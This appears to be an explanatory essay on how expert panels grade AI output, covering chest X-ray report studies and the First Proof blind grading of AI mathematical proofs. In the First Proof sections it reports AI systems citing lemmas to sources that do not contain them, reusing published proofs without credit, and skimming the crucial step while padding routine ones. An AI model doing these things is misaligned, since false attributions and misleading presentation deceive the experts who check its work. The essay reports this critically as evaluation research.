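Researchers can instead pay experts to write fresh reports from exactly the material that the AI received. This is a fairer test of skill at reading images, but it costs more and handicaps radiologists who normally work with the patient's history. The Flamingo-CXR preprint includes a similar test for individual diagnoses. Radiologists from a group of 18 labelled the Indian X-rays, and the study treated the majority opinion of five of them as correct for each image. Two other radiologists also labelled the images. Across six conditions, the AI reports were about as accurate overall as one of those two radiologists.

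Comparing one model with another helps a developer decide which version to keep or a hospital decide which product to buy, but it only ranks the systems, as in the OpenEvidence study. To compare them with human work as well, experts can grade reports from several models and from humans on the same scale. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), three thoracic radiologists graded reports from five models alongside radiologist-written reports from an emergency department.

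Human-written reports are worth grading even when a study asks only whether a report is acceptable. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*, Hwang and colleagues in South Korea had seven thoracic radiologists judge AI reports without a reference report. ReachMD, apparently describing the same study, says 88.4% of the AI reports and 89.2% of the radiologists' reports were judged acceptable. Without the radiologists' figure, a reader might see that more than one in ten AI reports was unacceptable and conclude that the AI falls well short of normal practice.

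If a hospital plans to have radiologists correct AI drafts, researchers should test the corrected drafts. Tanno and colleagues put radiologists' replacement passages into the AI reports, then asked different radiologists to compare the corrected reports with the original human-written ones. The share of cases in which at least one of two radiologists judged the AI report better or equivalent rose from 63% before correction to 80% after it in Indian cases, and from 54% to 66% in American cases. These percentages cover only reports that someone had corrected. Some corrections were clumsy, such as replacing a whole sentence with "Cardiomegaly" (an enlarged heart), so a corrected report could be more accurate but less pleasant to read.

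### The mix of cases

AI systems usually do better on normal X-rays, where a short and fairly standard report is often enough. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) evaluated chest X-ray reports written by MedGemma, a family of medical models that Google released for anyone to download and adapt. Experts rated 68% of its reports on normal X-rays as good as or better than the originals, but only 49% of those on abnormal X-rays.

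The overall result therefore depends on the proportion of normal cases. If 80% of the X-rays were normal, the combined figure would be

0.8 × 68% + 0.2 × 49% = 64.2%.

If only 20% were normal, it would be 52.8%. A developer could gain more than eleven points this way without changing the model.

Many researchers deliberately include a larger share of abnormal cases than a hospital would see, because normal chest X-rays reveal little about how a system describes disease. Only 82 of the 554 cases in the Flamingo-CXR preprint were normal. *Pilot Retrospective Evaluation of an AI Chest X-ray Report Generator*, a Brisbane study by Nicolson, Cooper and colleagues, spread 120 cases across eight common findings. Three consultant radiologists judged every case, and in 43% of the 360 judgements they preferred the AI report or had no preference. The 2026 preprint on CXRMate-2, which appears to describe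 the same evaluation, gives 45%. The result varied by finding, from 46% for simple pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) to 33% for pulmonary congestion. These figures are more comparable to MedGemma's 49% than to its 68%. The Met Office's rainfall study was similarly selective, including only days with medium or heavy rain.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by choosing two sets of 300 cases. One had the mix of patients they expected where the hospital planned to use MAIRA-X, and 62 of its cases showed a line or tube, such as a catheter or breathing tube. Every case in the other set showed at least one, and the researchers made sure to include rare and misplaced ones. A misplaced tube can be dangerous, but a small ordinary sample might contain hardly any, since only 7.7% of the lines and tubes in the Mayo Clinic's archive were misplaced.

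The results from the two sets are best read separately because they bear on different questions, but the study's main figures combine them. About 60% of the combined cases had a line or tube, compared with 24% in the whole archive. Both the human and the AI reports were better in the ordinary set, so the combined error rates are probably higher than the hospital would see in routine use.

Exclusions can also change the mix of cases. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2023), the study of Google's Med-PaLM M, left out cases where the original report mentioned several views or a past examination. This was reasonable for a test based on a single image, but it removed many patients whose doctors wanted to know what had changed. At the Mayo Clinic, 70% of chest X-rays had an earlier one for comparison. Researchers should set the rule for choosing cases before anyone sees the outputs, so that nobody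 can pick cases the new system handles well.

### What the experts may see

In the Flamingo-CXR preprint, the evaluating radiologists saw one frontal X-ray, but the people who wrote the original reports had often seen earlier images too. When a report compared the X-ray with a previous one, the evaluators could not check the comparison, and the researchers included such references in their category of incorrect findings. Some of the human "errors" may therefore have been correct statements. The AI reports also contained such references, because a model trained on reports like these can learn to mention earlier scans it was not given.

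The MAIRA-X reviewers saw the current images and any earlier ones, so they could check whether a tube had moved or fluid had increased. This is much of what doctors want to know about patients in intensive care.

Showing experts a reference report makes grading easier, but it can also lead them to repeat the reference's mistakes. In one of the Med-PaLM M tasks, radiologists graded a single AI report alongside the X-ray and the original report, which the form marked as the reference. They were still supposed to judge the image for themselves, but if the original missed a rib fracture, a radiologist who relied on it might miss the fracture too. Tanno and colleagues objected that the design assumes the original is accurate, and in their own error task they showed each report without a reference.

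Zanardo, Albano and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, gave five medical professionals 104 lower-back MRI reports by radiologists and 21 by ChatGPT-4o, in random order and without the images. A radiologist and two trainee radiologists scored the reports from 1 to 5 on qualities including the completeness of the findings and the accuracy of the conclusions. A general practitioner and an orthopaedic surgeon scored only how easy the reports were to understand.

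The radiologists' reports scored higher on nearly every measure. For imaging findings, both trainees gave them a median of 5 and the AI reports a median of 2. But the raters saw only the text, so they couldn't check it against the patient's spine images. Their scores for completeness and accuracy therefore measured how detailed and coherent a report seemed.

ChatGPT-4o wrote its reports from clinical scenarios that the researchers had constructed, not from scans. Its reports therefore covered different cases from the human ones, and some of the difference in scores may come from the scenarios. One trainee also identified 14 of the 21 AI reports without mistaking any human report for AI, so blinding did not work well for everyone. The study shows that these readers preferred how radiologists write, but it cannot establish whether radiologists or ChatGPT-4o would describe a given spine more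 accurately.

### The wording of the question

In a breast imaging study from Milan, the same physicians gave nearly opposite answers to two questions about the same texts. For *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, Magni, Pavan and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-4 simplify ten reports on mammograms and ultrasound scans in 50 words each. Ten breast radiologists and ten other physicians then compared every original with its simplified version, giving 200 evaluations.

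When asked which version they personally preferred, the physicians chose the radiologist's report in 148 of the 200 evaluations. When asked which was better for patients, they chose the AI text in 162. So in at least 110 evaluations, a physician preferred the radiologist's report but considered the AI text better for the patient. Both answers make sense because an oncologist planning treatment needs the exact size and position of a lump, while most patients first want to know whether it is likely to be cancer.

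These physicians knew which text was which, so this part of the study was not blinded. Some may have favoured a colleague's work. But they knew the sources when they answered both questions, so that knowledge can't easily explain why the answers reversed.

The researchers also surveyed 314 patients, who preferred the AI text in 63.3% of 2,965 evaluations without knowing the source of either text. The AI text was a short, plain summary, but the baseline was a technical report written for doctors. Patients might have liked a radiologist's own 50-word summary just as much. The result is good evidence that patients want simpler reports, but weaker evidence that AI is better than radiologists at writing them.

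Asking experts about consequences can also give a more favourable result than asking about quality. Experts rated 49% of MedGemma's abnormal reports and 68% of its normal ones as equal or superior to the originals, but they judged that 81% of its reports would probably lead to the same or better clinical decisions. A report that leaves out an old, healed fracture, for example, can be worse than the original without changing what the doctor does next.

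*Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), a study of how the choice of reference report affects evaluation, defines its answer options unusually clearly. Radiologists compared original reports with alternative versions and chose one of three answers. "Equivalent" meant that a treating physician would identify the same findings and make the same decisions from either report. A "minor discrepancy" was a difference in style, structure, terminology or detail that would not affect what the physician did, and a "major discrepancy" could lead to a different decision. These definitions give every radiologist the same standard. If radiologists are asked only which report is "better", one may reward thoroughness and another brevity.

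The reasons experts give can show which standard they used. In the Brisbane study, the radiologists could attribute a preference to precision (whether the report's statements were correct), recall (whether it included everything important) or readability. They more often preferred the human reports for precision and recall, and the AI reports for readability. The MAIRA-X reviewers were told to ignore style.

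"Acceptable" is a lower standard than it may sound. The South Korean radiologists found AI and human reports acceptable about equally often, but according to ReachMD, most of the thoracic radiologists surveyed did not consider the AI reports reliable enough to replace human ones. These findings may be consistent, because a radiologist can accept nearly every report they review and still worry about the worst mistakes a system might make over thousands of patients.

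### The form of the answer

Experts can rank several outputs, choose between two, grade each output on a scale or mark its errors. These methods give different information and take different amounts of the experts' time.

Ranking produces many comparisons quickly. Ranking four reports, for example, gives six pairwise comparisons. In the side-by-side task for Med-PaLM M, radiologists ranked three AI reports and one human report for each X-ray, with no ties allowed. This is a good way to compare versions of a model, but the share of first places can mislead. If all four reports were equally good, an AI report would come first three times out of four because three of the four reports are from AI. Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each AI system with the human report separately.

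Pairwise comparison is simpler for the expert and can show small differences that a coarse scale would miss. It works best with an option for ties, because otherwise experts who see no difference have to guess.

Unlike a preference, a scale can also measure absolute quality if its steps have clear meanings. The emergency department study used four grades: unacceptable, acceptable after major revision, acceptable after minor revision, and acceptable as is. Its standard criterion counted reports that needed no more than minor revision, and its stringent criterion counted only those that needed none. A hospital where radiologists will edit every draft can use the standard figure, but one that hopes to send out reports unedited needs the stringent figure, and even that would not be enough on its own.

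When the steps of a scale aren't defined, experts use it differently. In the lower-back study, the qualified radiologist gave the human reports a median of 3 for imaging findings, while both trainees gave them 5. All three thought the human reports were better, but an average of their scores would depend heavily on who took part.

Marking errors takes the most work and gives the most specific results. The MAIRA-X reviewers read each report sentence by sentence, corrected what was wrong and added what was missing. They labelled each error as clinically significant or not, then graded the whole report from 1 to 3. Compared with the originals, the AI reports were weakest on omissions. A reviewer thought something was missing from 12.7% of AI reports and 8.0% of originals, while the shares with sentences that needed correcting were closer, at 12.3% and 11.0%. A radiologist who checks an AI draft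 should therefore look carefully for missing findings, which are harder to notice than wrong ones.

Even marking errors is partly a matter of opinion. Three radiologists reviewed every MAIRA-X case, and over 80% of the errors were marked by only one of them. Trainees also labelled more errors as clinically significant than senior radiologists did.

### From votes to a headline

When experts disagree, researchers need a rule for combining their votes. The Flamingo-CXR preprint emphasises the share of cases in which at least one of two radiologists judged the AI report better or equivalent, which was over 60% in both countries. The journal version instead requires at least half the panel to give that judgement. The two rules are the same for a panel of two, since one radiologist is half the panel, but they differ for larger panels.

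The following invented example has five cases and four radiologists. Each cell shows which report the radiologist preferred, or "equal" for a tie. The last two columns show whether the case counts in the AI's favour.

| Case | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 | Radiologist 4 | At least one of the first two | Half or more of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | AI | Equal | AI | Yes | Yes |
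| 2 | Equal | Human | Human | Human | Yes | No |
| 3 | Human | AI | Human | Human | Yes | No |
| 4 | Human | Equal | AI | Human | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Human | Human | Human | Human | No | No |

If only the first two radiologists had taken part, the AI report would have been "better or equivalent" in 80% of cases. With all four and the rule of half or more, the figure is 40%, and it would be 20% if the rule required more than half. The individual votes are much less ambiguous, with 12 for the human report, 5 for the AI report and 3 ties. The win difference for the AI is (5 − 12) / 20, or −35%.

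The human report also scores 80% under the "at least one" rule, because at least one of the first two radiologists judged it better or equivalent in every case but the first. A headline that gives only the AI's 80% would be accurate but would mislead most readers about which did better.

The effect is easy to calculate if radiologists vote independently. When each has a probability q of judging the AI report at least equivalent, the probability that at least one of two does so is

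1 − (1 − q)².

Tanno and colleagues give 43% as the overall rate for the American cases. With q = 0.43, the formula gives about 68%. Real radiologists look at the same reports, so they tend to agree more than the formula assumes, which lowers the figure. Both radiologists preferred the original report in 38% of the abnormal American cases, and at least one did not in the other 62%. The rule is described still more loosely in the preprint's abstract, according to which at least one radiologist "preferred" the AI report in over 60% of cases, although the count includes ties.

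Counting ties as successes also means that two equally good systems both score above 50%. If a fraction t of the votes are ties and the rest divide evenly, each report is "better or equivalent" in (1 + t) / 2 of the votes, which is 65% when 30% are ties. A system can therefore score above 50% and still lose more comparisons than it wins. A figure below 50% is easier to interpret because it means experts chose the human report outright more than half the time. The Brisbane radiologists did so in 57% of their judgements.

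The main results from these chest X-ray studies use several different rules:

| System | Cases | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo-CXR | Intensive care | Better or equivalent, by half or more of the panel | 56.1% |
| Flamingo-CXR | Inpatients and outpatients | Better or equivalent, by half or more of the panel | 77.7% |
| CXRMate-2 | Eight common findings | Better or equivalent, counting each vote | 43% or 45% |
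| MedGemma | Normal X-rays | Equal or superior | 68% |
| MedGemma | Abnormal X-rays | Equal or superior | 49% |
| MAIRA-X | Ordinary set and line-and-tube set combined | Acceptable without changes | 79.3% (originals 84.6%) |

The results in this table can't be used to rank the systems. CXRMate-2 was tested on mostly abnormal cases, and every row except the last counted a tie as a success. MAIRA-X's reports did not need to match a rival report. Its 79.3% is informative mainly because the same reviewers also graded the original reports.

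Results also depend on whether a study scores sentences or whole reports. For MAIRA-X, 97.4% of sentences were free of errors, compared with 97.7% for the radiologists, but the gap in reports acceptable without changes was more than five percentage points. Most sentences in a chest X-ray report are routine, so a few errors barely change the percentage of correct sentences. Scoring by sentence also offers no obvious way to count a finding that the report omits. Patients receive whole reports, so the rate per report is usually more informative.

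Sharma and colleagues report critical errors in 4.6% of the AI reports and 3.0% of the original reports, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.006). Because the reviewers had disagreed so often, the three most senior radiologists re-examined every case in which anyone had marked a critical error and kept only the errors that a majority of them confirmed. The rates fell to 3.1% and 1.2%. This second review could remove errors but not add any that everyone had missed, so neither rate could rise. It made the AI look safer by its own rate but worse relative to the original reports, because the AI's rate went from about one and a half times theirs to about two and a half times.

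Word choice can also make a difference. In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting*, an earlier account of the study, Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues called critical error rates of 3.0% and 4.6% "comparable". In the later version, they gave the same percentages but wrote that the AI reports had slightly more critical errors.

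## Blind grading of mathematical proofs

In June 2026, four AI systems tried and failed to prove the same theorem about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The theorem was one of ten problems from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI on research questions whose answers they know but have not yet published. As Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues report in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026), one solution made real progress but was openly incomplete. Another proved only a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. ChatGPT's solution relied on a result it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such result. The fourth solution began with two false inequalities.

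Referees have to judge whether a proof is correct before they say which one they prefer. If the referees had only ranked these solutions, the incomplete one would probably have ranked first, and there would still have been no AI proof of the theorem. Mathematicians build on one another's theorems, so a gap in one proof undermines every later result that depends on it, whereas a doctor or a forecaster can often use the better of two imperfect outputs.

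Preferences become informative once several proofs are correct. On another of the ten problems, all four systems found a valid counterexample, so the referees could compare how well the solutions were written. One referee called ProofCouncil's solution "the closest facsimile to one that might be written by an actual mathematician". Another referee objected to the phrase "structurally mandates" in a different system's solution.

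Journal referees judge a proof's correctness and exposition together. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a history of proof and peer review, divides a mathematics referee's job into five questions, including whether the proof is correct and whether the exposition is adequate. Journals have rarely needed to separate these questions because the same few people read the same manuscript. For long proofs, correctness is what referees are least able to guarantee, though most of the public thinks of refereeing as a check on it. A formal proof checker can settle whether a proof is correct but hardly any of the other questions. Over three batches of problems, First Proof moved from having no formal grades to scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately.

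### February 2026: no formal grading

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions from their own research, each of which they had answered with a proof of at most five pages. They kept the answers encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions with any AI system. They then posted their solutions, and mathematicians discussed the AI solutions on a public message board. Nobody assigned referees or gave formal verdicts.

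The AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, according to Moskowitz, but the organisers found some of the solutions nearly impossible to vet. They also couldn't tell how much help the systems had received. Some entries seemed to come from week-long dialogues with mathematicians, and Lauren Williams of Harvard, one of the organisers, asked in Scientific American how anyone could judge "how much is human and how much is AI". A correct proof from such a dialogue is weak evidence of what the AI can do alone.

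### June 2026: ten problems and four verdicts

The organisers set up a foundation and ran the second batch themselves. Mathematicians contributed unpublished problems with proofs of at most eight pages. Before the test, each also described in writing what was new in the proof, how it worked and how hard it had been to find. Their estimates ranged from a few hours to four or five months of serious effort.

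The organisers then tried the candidate problems on several AI models, with a limit of 30 minutes. They dropped one problem because a model immediately reduced it to a known result, and another because a model found a paper from which the answer followed quickly. The models solved none of the remaining ten problems. This screening made the test harder than a random sample of research problems.

The systems tested were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three *harnesses*, programs that call AI models repeatedly to attempt a problem and check the work. Teams at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built ProofCouncil, a team at UCLA built Moonshot, and two Princeton researchers built Momus. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Server errors prevented ProofCouncil from answering one problem, which left 39 solutions to grade.

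Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The editors gave each solution an animal name, such as Ocelot, Badger or Marmot, and didn't tell the referees which system had produced it. Two or three referees read each solution. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics, but had to reach their own judgements. They gave most weight to correctness, also commented on novelty, exposition and citations, and recommended one of four verdicts:

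- **Essentially flawless:** any remaining disagreements are about style.
- **Minor revisions:** the solution has a few errors that are easy to correct.
- **Major revisions:** the strategy may work, but repairing the proof would take significant effort.
- **Reject:** the solution follows a strategy that is not clearly salvageable.

Some referees were unsure how to tell minor revisions from major ones. For solutions with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to imagine that a mathematician in the field had corrected it. The revision was minor if the referee would accept the correction without checking it, and major otherwise. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 received major revisions, and one referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to repair it.

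The editors also added a rule that a comprehensible and correct solution could not receive a verdict below minor revisions, however bad its exposition or citations. They then read the reports and gave each solution a single verdict. The first two verdicts on the scale counted as a pass.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
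| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 solutions passed, and seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. Momus did worst, but its developers found signs that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls. In Castelvecchi's *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (2026), Williams suggests that the three unsolved problems were further from anything already published than the rest, and may not have been harder.

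ProofCouncil passed on six problems, although Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives its score as six or seven because some answers were close to the threshold. The server errors also make the score uncertain. ProofCouncil used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as its main model and did at least as well as that model on every other problem, so Abouzaid and colleagues think it is plausible that ProofCouncil would also have solved the one it missed.

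A correctness verdict also depends on what counts as an answer. Problem 3 asked for which probabilities p an inequality always holds, and nobody knows the complete answer. The authors' main result was a proof for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, for every positive integer k, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6, a family of cases that appears to be new. It also found counterexamples for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. All three referees recommended minor revisions, so the solution passed without the authors' main result.

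### What a pass can hide

Twelve of the 17 passing solutions received minor revisions, but their faults were very different. Problem 2 was a variant of Richard Schwartz's published theorem that a paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. Three systems solved the variant by adapting Schwartz's proof. ProofCouncil followed his proof line by line in places and reused its terminology and labels without citing it. Abouzaid and colleagues acknowledge that a journal would probably have rejected such a paper at once, but it passed First Proof with minor revisions because the mathematics was correct.

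ChatGPT cited Schwartz's paper only as background for the second half of its solution, although the first half also followed it closely. On problem 1, referees noticed that two solutions used arguments similar to earlier work by the mathematician Turetsky, which neither cited. They couldn't establish whether the systems had drawn on that work, but thought it reasonably likely because one of Turetsky's titles shares keywords with the problem. In all, the referees flagged missing or wrong references in at least 11 of the 17 passing solutions.

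A false citation can do more harm than a missing one, because it can take the place of a proof. On problem 3, ChatGPT and Moonshot both attributed two key lemmas to sources that do not appear to contain them. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a conjecture that is still open. On problem 5, ChatGPT cited a theorem that holds *almost everywhere* (outside a negligible set of exceptions) as though it held everywhere. Getting from "almost everywhere" to "everywhere" was the main difficulty of the problem, but Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have trouble finding the mistake.

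Referees also repeatedly found that solutions covered the routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hard one. ChatGPT's solution to problem 8 was lucid and spent a long time on easy material, but for the crucial step it gave one vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments and some irrelevant citations. Moonshot's solution to problem 9, which passed, explained that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. A grader who checked a few passages at random would mostly find careful, correct work in solutions like these, even when the main step was missing, so referees have to find the hardest step and check it closely.

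The top verdict covered almost as wide a range of proofs. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 5, a question about randomly disturbed heat flow, was rated essentially flawless and took a new route. One of its intermediate results was stronger than its counterpart in the mathematicians' own proof. Two solutions to problem 6 were also rated essentially flawless, but one referee said that ChatGPT's had its "conceptual underpinnings stripped out", and another called it badly written. Both kinds of proof establish their theorems, but a mathematician would probably learn more from one like ProofCouncil's.

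### Where the referees disagreed

The referees disagreed on whether a solution should pass for only one of the 39 solutions, according to the individual recommendations listed in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). That list differs from the organisers' account on a few solutions, but the differences do not affect this count. The radiologists who marked errors in the MAIRA-X reports agreed far less often.

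The mathematicians' agreement is less impressive because they worked in the same place and could talk to each other. Many of the rejected solutions were also easy to mark as wrong, since several were openly incomplete and others were attempted proofs of a false statement.

The referees disagreed only on Moonshot's solution to problem 7, for which two recommended minor revisions and the third recommended major revisions. The solution used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it. The referees took it to mean a condition from the original problem, and on that reading the proof was correct. They all agreed the solution was too badly written to publish, but under the editors' rule its grade was minor revisions.

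The referees of ProofCouncil's solution to problem 8 debated whether it needed major revisions or should be rejected. The proof depended on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof, but found only some ideas for one. Two recommended major revisions and one recommended rejection, and the editors rejected it. The choice did not affect the score, since both verdicts count as a fail, but it shows that the categories can be hard to apply, because a referee may have to do new research to find out how much work a repair would take.

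One referee placed ChatGPT's solution to problem 10 "between requiring major revisions and outright rejection". The main strategy was coherent, but the solution did not prove the central technical result. All three referees eventually recommended major revisions.

Referees who agreed that a solution should pass could still disagree about whether it contained an error. According to Jiang and colleagues, one referee considered Momus's solution to problem 7 flawless, another found only citation problems, and a third flagged a mathematical error or gap. ChatGPT's solution to the same problem received the same three recommendations, but the editors rated it essentially flawless and rated Momus's as needing minor revisions. The editors used their own judgement of the written reports, so their verdicts can't be reconstructed from the recommendations alone.

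### October 2026: three scores and negative marks

For the third batch, thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade solutions to ten new problems. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A correct proof that used others' work without adequate credit could now score high on correctness and low on attribution.

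Referees scored correctness from −1 to 1. According to Jiang and colleagues, each solution received the average of its referees' scores and counted as correct if that average was at least 0.5. A system could also decline to answer and receive zero.

| System | Base model | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, mainly GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Used directly | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
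| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Humanize was the only entrant built on an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, and all of its solutions contained major errors. MerLean, a harness around GPT-6 Astra, solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness does not always help.

First Proof (2026) says that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in the previous batch. This is correct for OpenAI's model, which went from five to seven. The June verdicts gave ProofCouncil six passes, so it gained three, unless the problem it missed because of server errors counts as solved. Some of the change may come from the problems rather than the systems, because the two batches had different problems and the human proofs in the third batch could be up to 12 pages long.

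Scoring each quality separately revealed faults that a single pass mark would have hidden. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, so at least three of its seven correct solutions lacked them. Seven of ProofCouncil's solutions had adequate citations. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average scores for exposition, even though nine out of ten were correct.

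First Proof introduced negative marks to encourage systems to give no answer rather than a wrong one. Suppose a correct solution scores 1, a wrong one scores −1, and a system has probability p of being right. Its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than one half, so a system maximizes its total by declining whenever it is more likely to be wrong than right. The penalty reflects the time experts spend checking solutions. In the second batch, mathematicians needed hours to decipher even some of the correct ones.

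Siege, Anthropic's entry, declined five problems and got three of the other five right. With the example's extreme marks of 1 and −1, it would score 3 − 2 = 1. A system that answered all ten problems and got four right would score 4 − 6 = −2, but it would beat Siege four to three in a simple count of correct solutions. First Proof's headline results use the simple count, which treats declining a problem the same as getting it wrong.

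Averaging correctness scores is also a questionable way to deal with disagreement. Astra scored 0.67 on a problem about geodesic boundaries, which is the average of two full marks and a zero. An average summarizes opinions about a proof's style fairly well, but if one referee finds a fatal error, the proof is wrong even though the other two missed it. It would be safer to have the referees discuss a suspected error until they agree whether it is real.

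### Weak points in the design

In the second batch, the problem authors suggested the referees. They know who is qualified, which matters in subjects where only a few people can check a proof. But they may suggest colleagues who share their views about what is interesting or how to approach the problem. The problem authors' quick opinions of the solutions also influenced whether the editors assigned two referees or three.

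At least one referee had a personal stake. A reviewer of Moonshot's solution to problem 2 noted that other papers were cited and added that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not". The missing paper was Schwartz's, so the reviewer was almost certainly Schwartz, who had also set the problem. Schwartz was well placed to recognise the borrowing but also had reason to resent it. The solution still passed, and all of its referees recommended minor revisions. To avoid the conflict, the editors could have asked Schwartz to report on the borrowing and left the verdict to others.

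The referees could also compare the AI solutions with the authors' own. This made checking easier, but it might have led them to favour familiar approaches, much as a reference report can influence a radiologist. They still recognised ProofCouncil's new approach to problem 5.

The 30 referees wrote about 100 reports in two days, or more than three each, while journals often take half a year or more to review a single proof. A referee in a hurry is more likely to miss a subtle error than to invent one, so any refereeing mistakes probably made the systems look better. First Proof partly compensates by publishing the solutions and referee reports, so other mathematicians can look for errors the referees missed.

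Each batch had only ten problems, so one verdict changed a system's score by ten percentage points. Small differences between systems may therefore be due to chance.

The referees in the second batch also knew that every solution came from AI. Gilbert explains in *First Proof, Second Proof* that the plan was for other mathematicians to assess the human proofs a few weeks before the test. One referee read each human proof, and their authors revised some of them in response, but the AI systems had no chance to revise. The third batch seems to have kept this arrangement, since First Proof describes an earlier round of refereeing for human submissions and has the October reviewers grading AI solutions.

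The referees graded only AI proofs and knew it, so their scores can't show whether that knowledge made them harsher. There is also no fair human score to compare with the AI scores, although the headline of Castelvecchi's article says humans outperformed AI. The human contributors entered only problems they had already solved, which in effect gave them ten out of ten. Some had also worked for weeks or months, while the AI systems had a day.

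First Proof could test for bias by giving the human proofs animal names too and withholding the authors' solutions until grading was over. In the second batch, this would have added ten solutions to the 39, or about a quarter more work for the referees.

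## Keeping experts blind and finding their biases

Even if First Proof gave its human proofs animal names, the referees might recognise them by their style. In medical studies, experts' ability to tell AI writing from human writing has ranged from no better than chance to near-perfect. Experts who can't tell may still have other biases, such as a preference for their own work or for their hospital's way of writing. Some of these biases are easier to avoid when choosing the experts than to correct afterwards.

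### Choosing the experts

Researchers use the word "expert" loosely. *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026) had eight urologists judge research abstracts, but seven were residents, who are still training in the specialty. *The detectability paradox* (Rouhizadeh, Sandralegar and colleagues, 2026) had nine medical experts. Its abstract describes five of them as residents, while its methods section describes the same five as master's students.

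Evaluators' experience can matter more for finding errors than for choosing the better answer. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three doctors with one, four and 23 years of experience compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 drug queries at a German hospital with those of the hospital's own physicians. Each doctor preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. But the most experienced doctor found factual errors in 39 of ChatGPT's answers, while the other two found them in 32 and 23. A panel of trainees might therefore rank two systems correctly and still miss many errors. Some of the difference may be personal, since there was only one doctor at each level and the one with one year of experience found errors in more answers than the one with four.

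Experts should also have no stake in the result. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026), the reviewers had not helped write the questions or set up the models. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, the Korean emergency department study, the three radiologists who graded the reports were also authors, and one of them ran the statistical analysis. The authors' affiliations include Soombit.ai, which makes AIRead, the system that did best. The radiologists accepted 84.5% of AIRead's reports with at most minor revision, compared with 74.3% of the human-written reports. They graded blind, so this doesn't prove favouritism, but an outside panel would have removed the doubt. Authors who grade may also recognise a system's output from having seen it before.

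Experts who judge their own work have a more personal stake. So did the First Proof referee who reviewed a solution that had borrowed from the referee's own paper without citing it. Researchers can assign such cases to other experts or report them separately from the rest.

Researchers also have to decide whether to train the panel. Vollmer and colleagues had their reviewers score ten pilot answers together and discuss the differences. Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, gave no training, because they wanted clinicians' ordinary opinions. Training makes sense when experts judge correctness, since they should all apply the same standard, but when they are asked for preferences, it can teach them to prefer what the researchers prefer.

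### Hiding the source

The first step is to remove names and anything else that identifies the source. *AI for evidence-based treatment recommendation in oncology* removed model names, metadata and formatting from five models' answers and put them all in one font and layout. No evaluator reported recognising a model, although people can recognise a style without mentioning it. Hack and colleagues changed the section headings of published abstracts to match those of the AI versions. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* acknowledges that wording and list structure can still reveal which model wrote an answer.

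Length is harder to match. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Model Counseling for Continuous Glucose Monitoring in Diabetes* suggested 150 to 250 words to the clinicians who wrote answers but set no limit for the AI. Hack and colleagues asked three AI models for abstracts of 230 to 250 words, and 35 of the 45 AI abstracts were longer. They left the human abstracts at their published lengths of 135 to 572 words, while the AI abstracts ranged from 241 to 377. The three shortest abstracts and the longest were all human, so an observant reader could use length as a clue to who wrote them.

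Giving people and models the same length limit is better than trimming their texts afterwards, because trimming changes what the experts judge. If a system would give a hospital 275-word reports, a study of 40-word versions tests something the hospital wouldn't use. In that case it makes more sense to keep the reports at full length and measure how length affects the experts' judgments.

Researchers should then randomise the order of the cases, and of the outputs within each case, separately for each expert. Hack and colleagues shuffled their abstracts once and showed everyone the same sequence. If the reviewers had grown tired or suspicious towards the end, they would have rated the last few abstracts lower, and nobody could have distinguished this from a real difference in quality.

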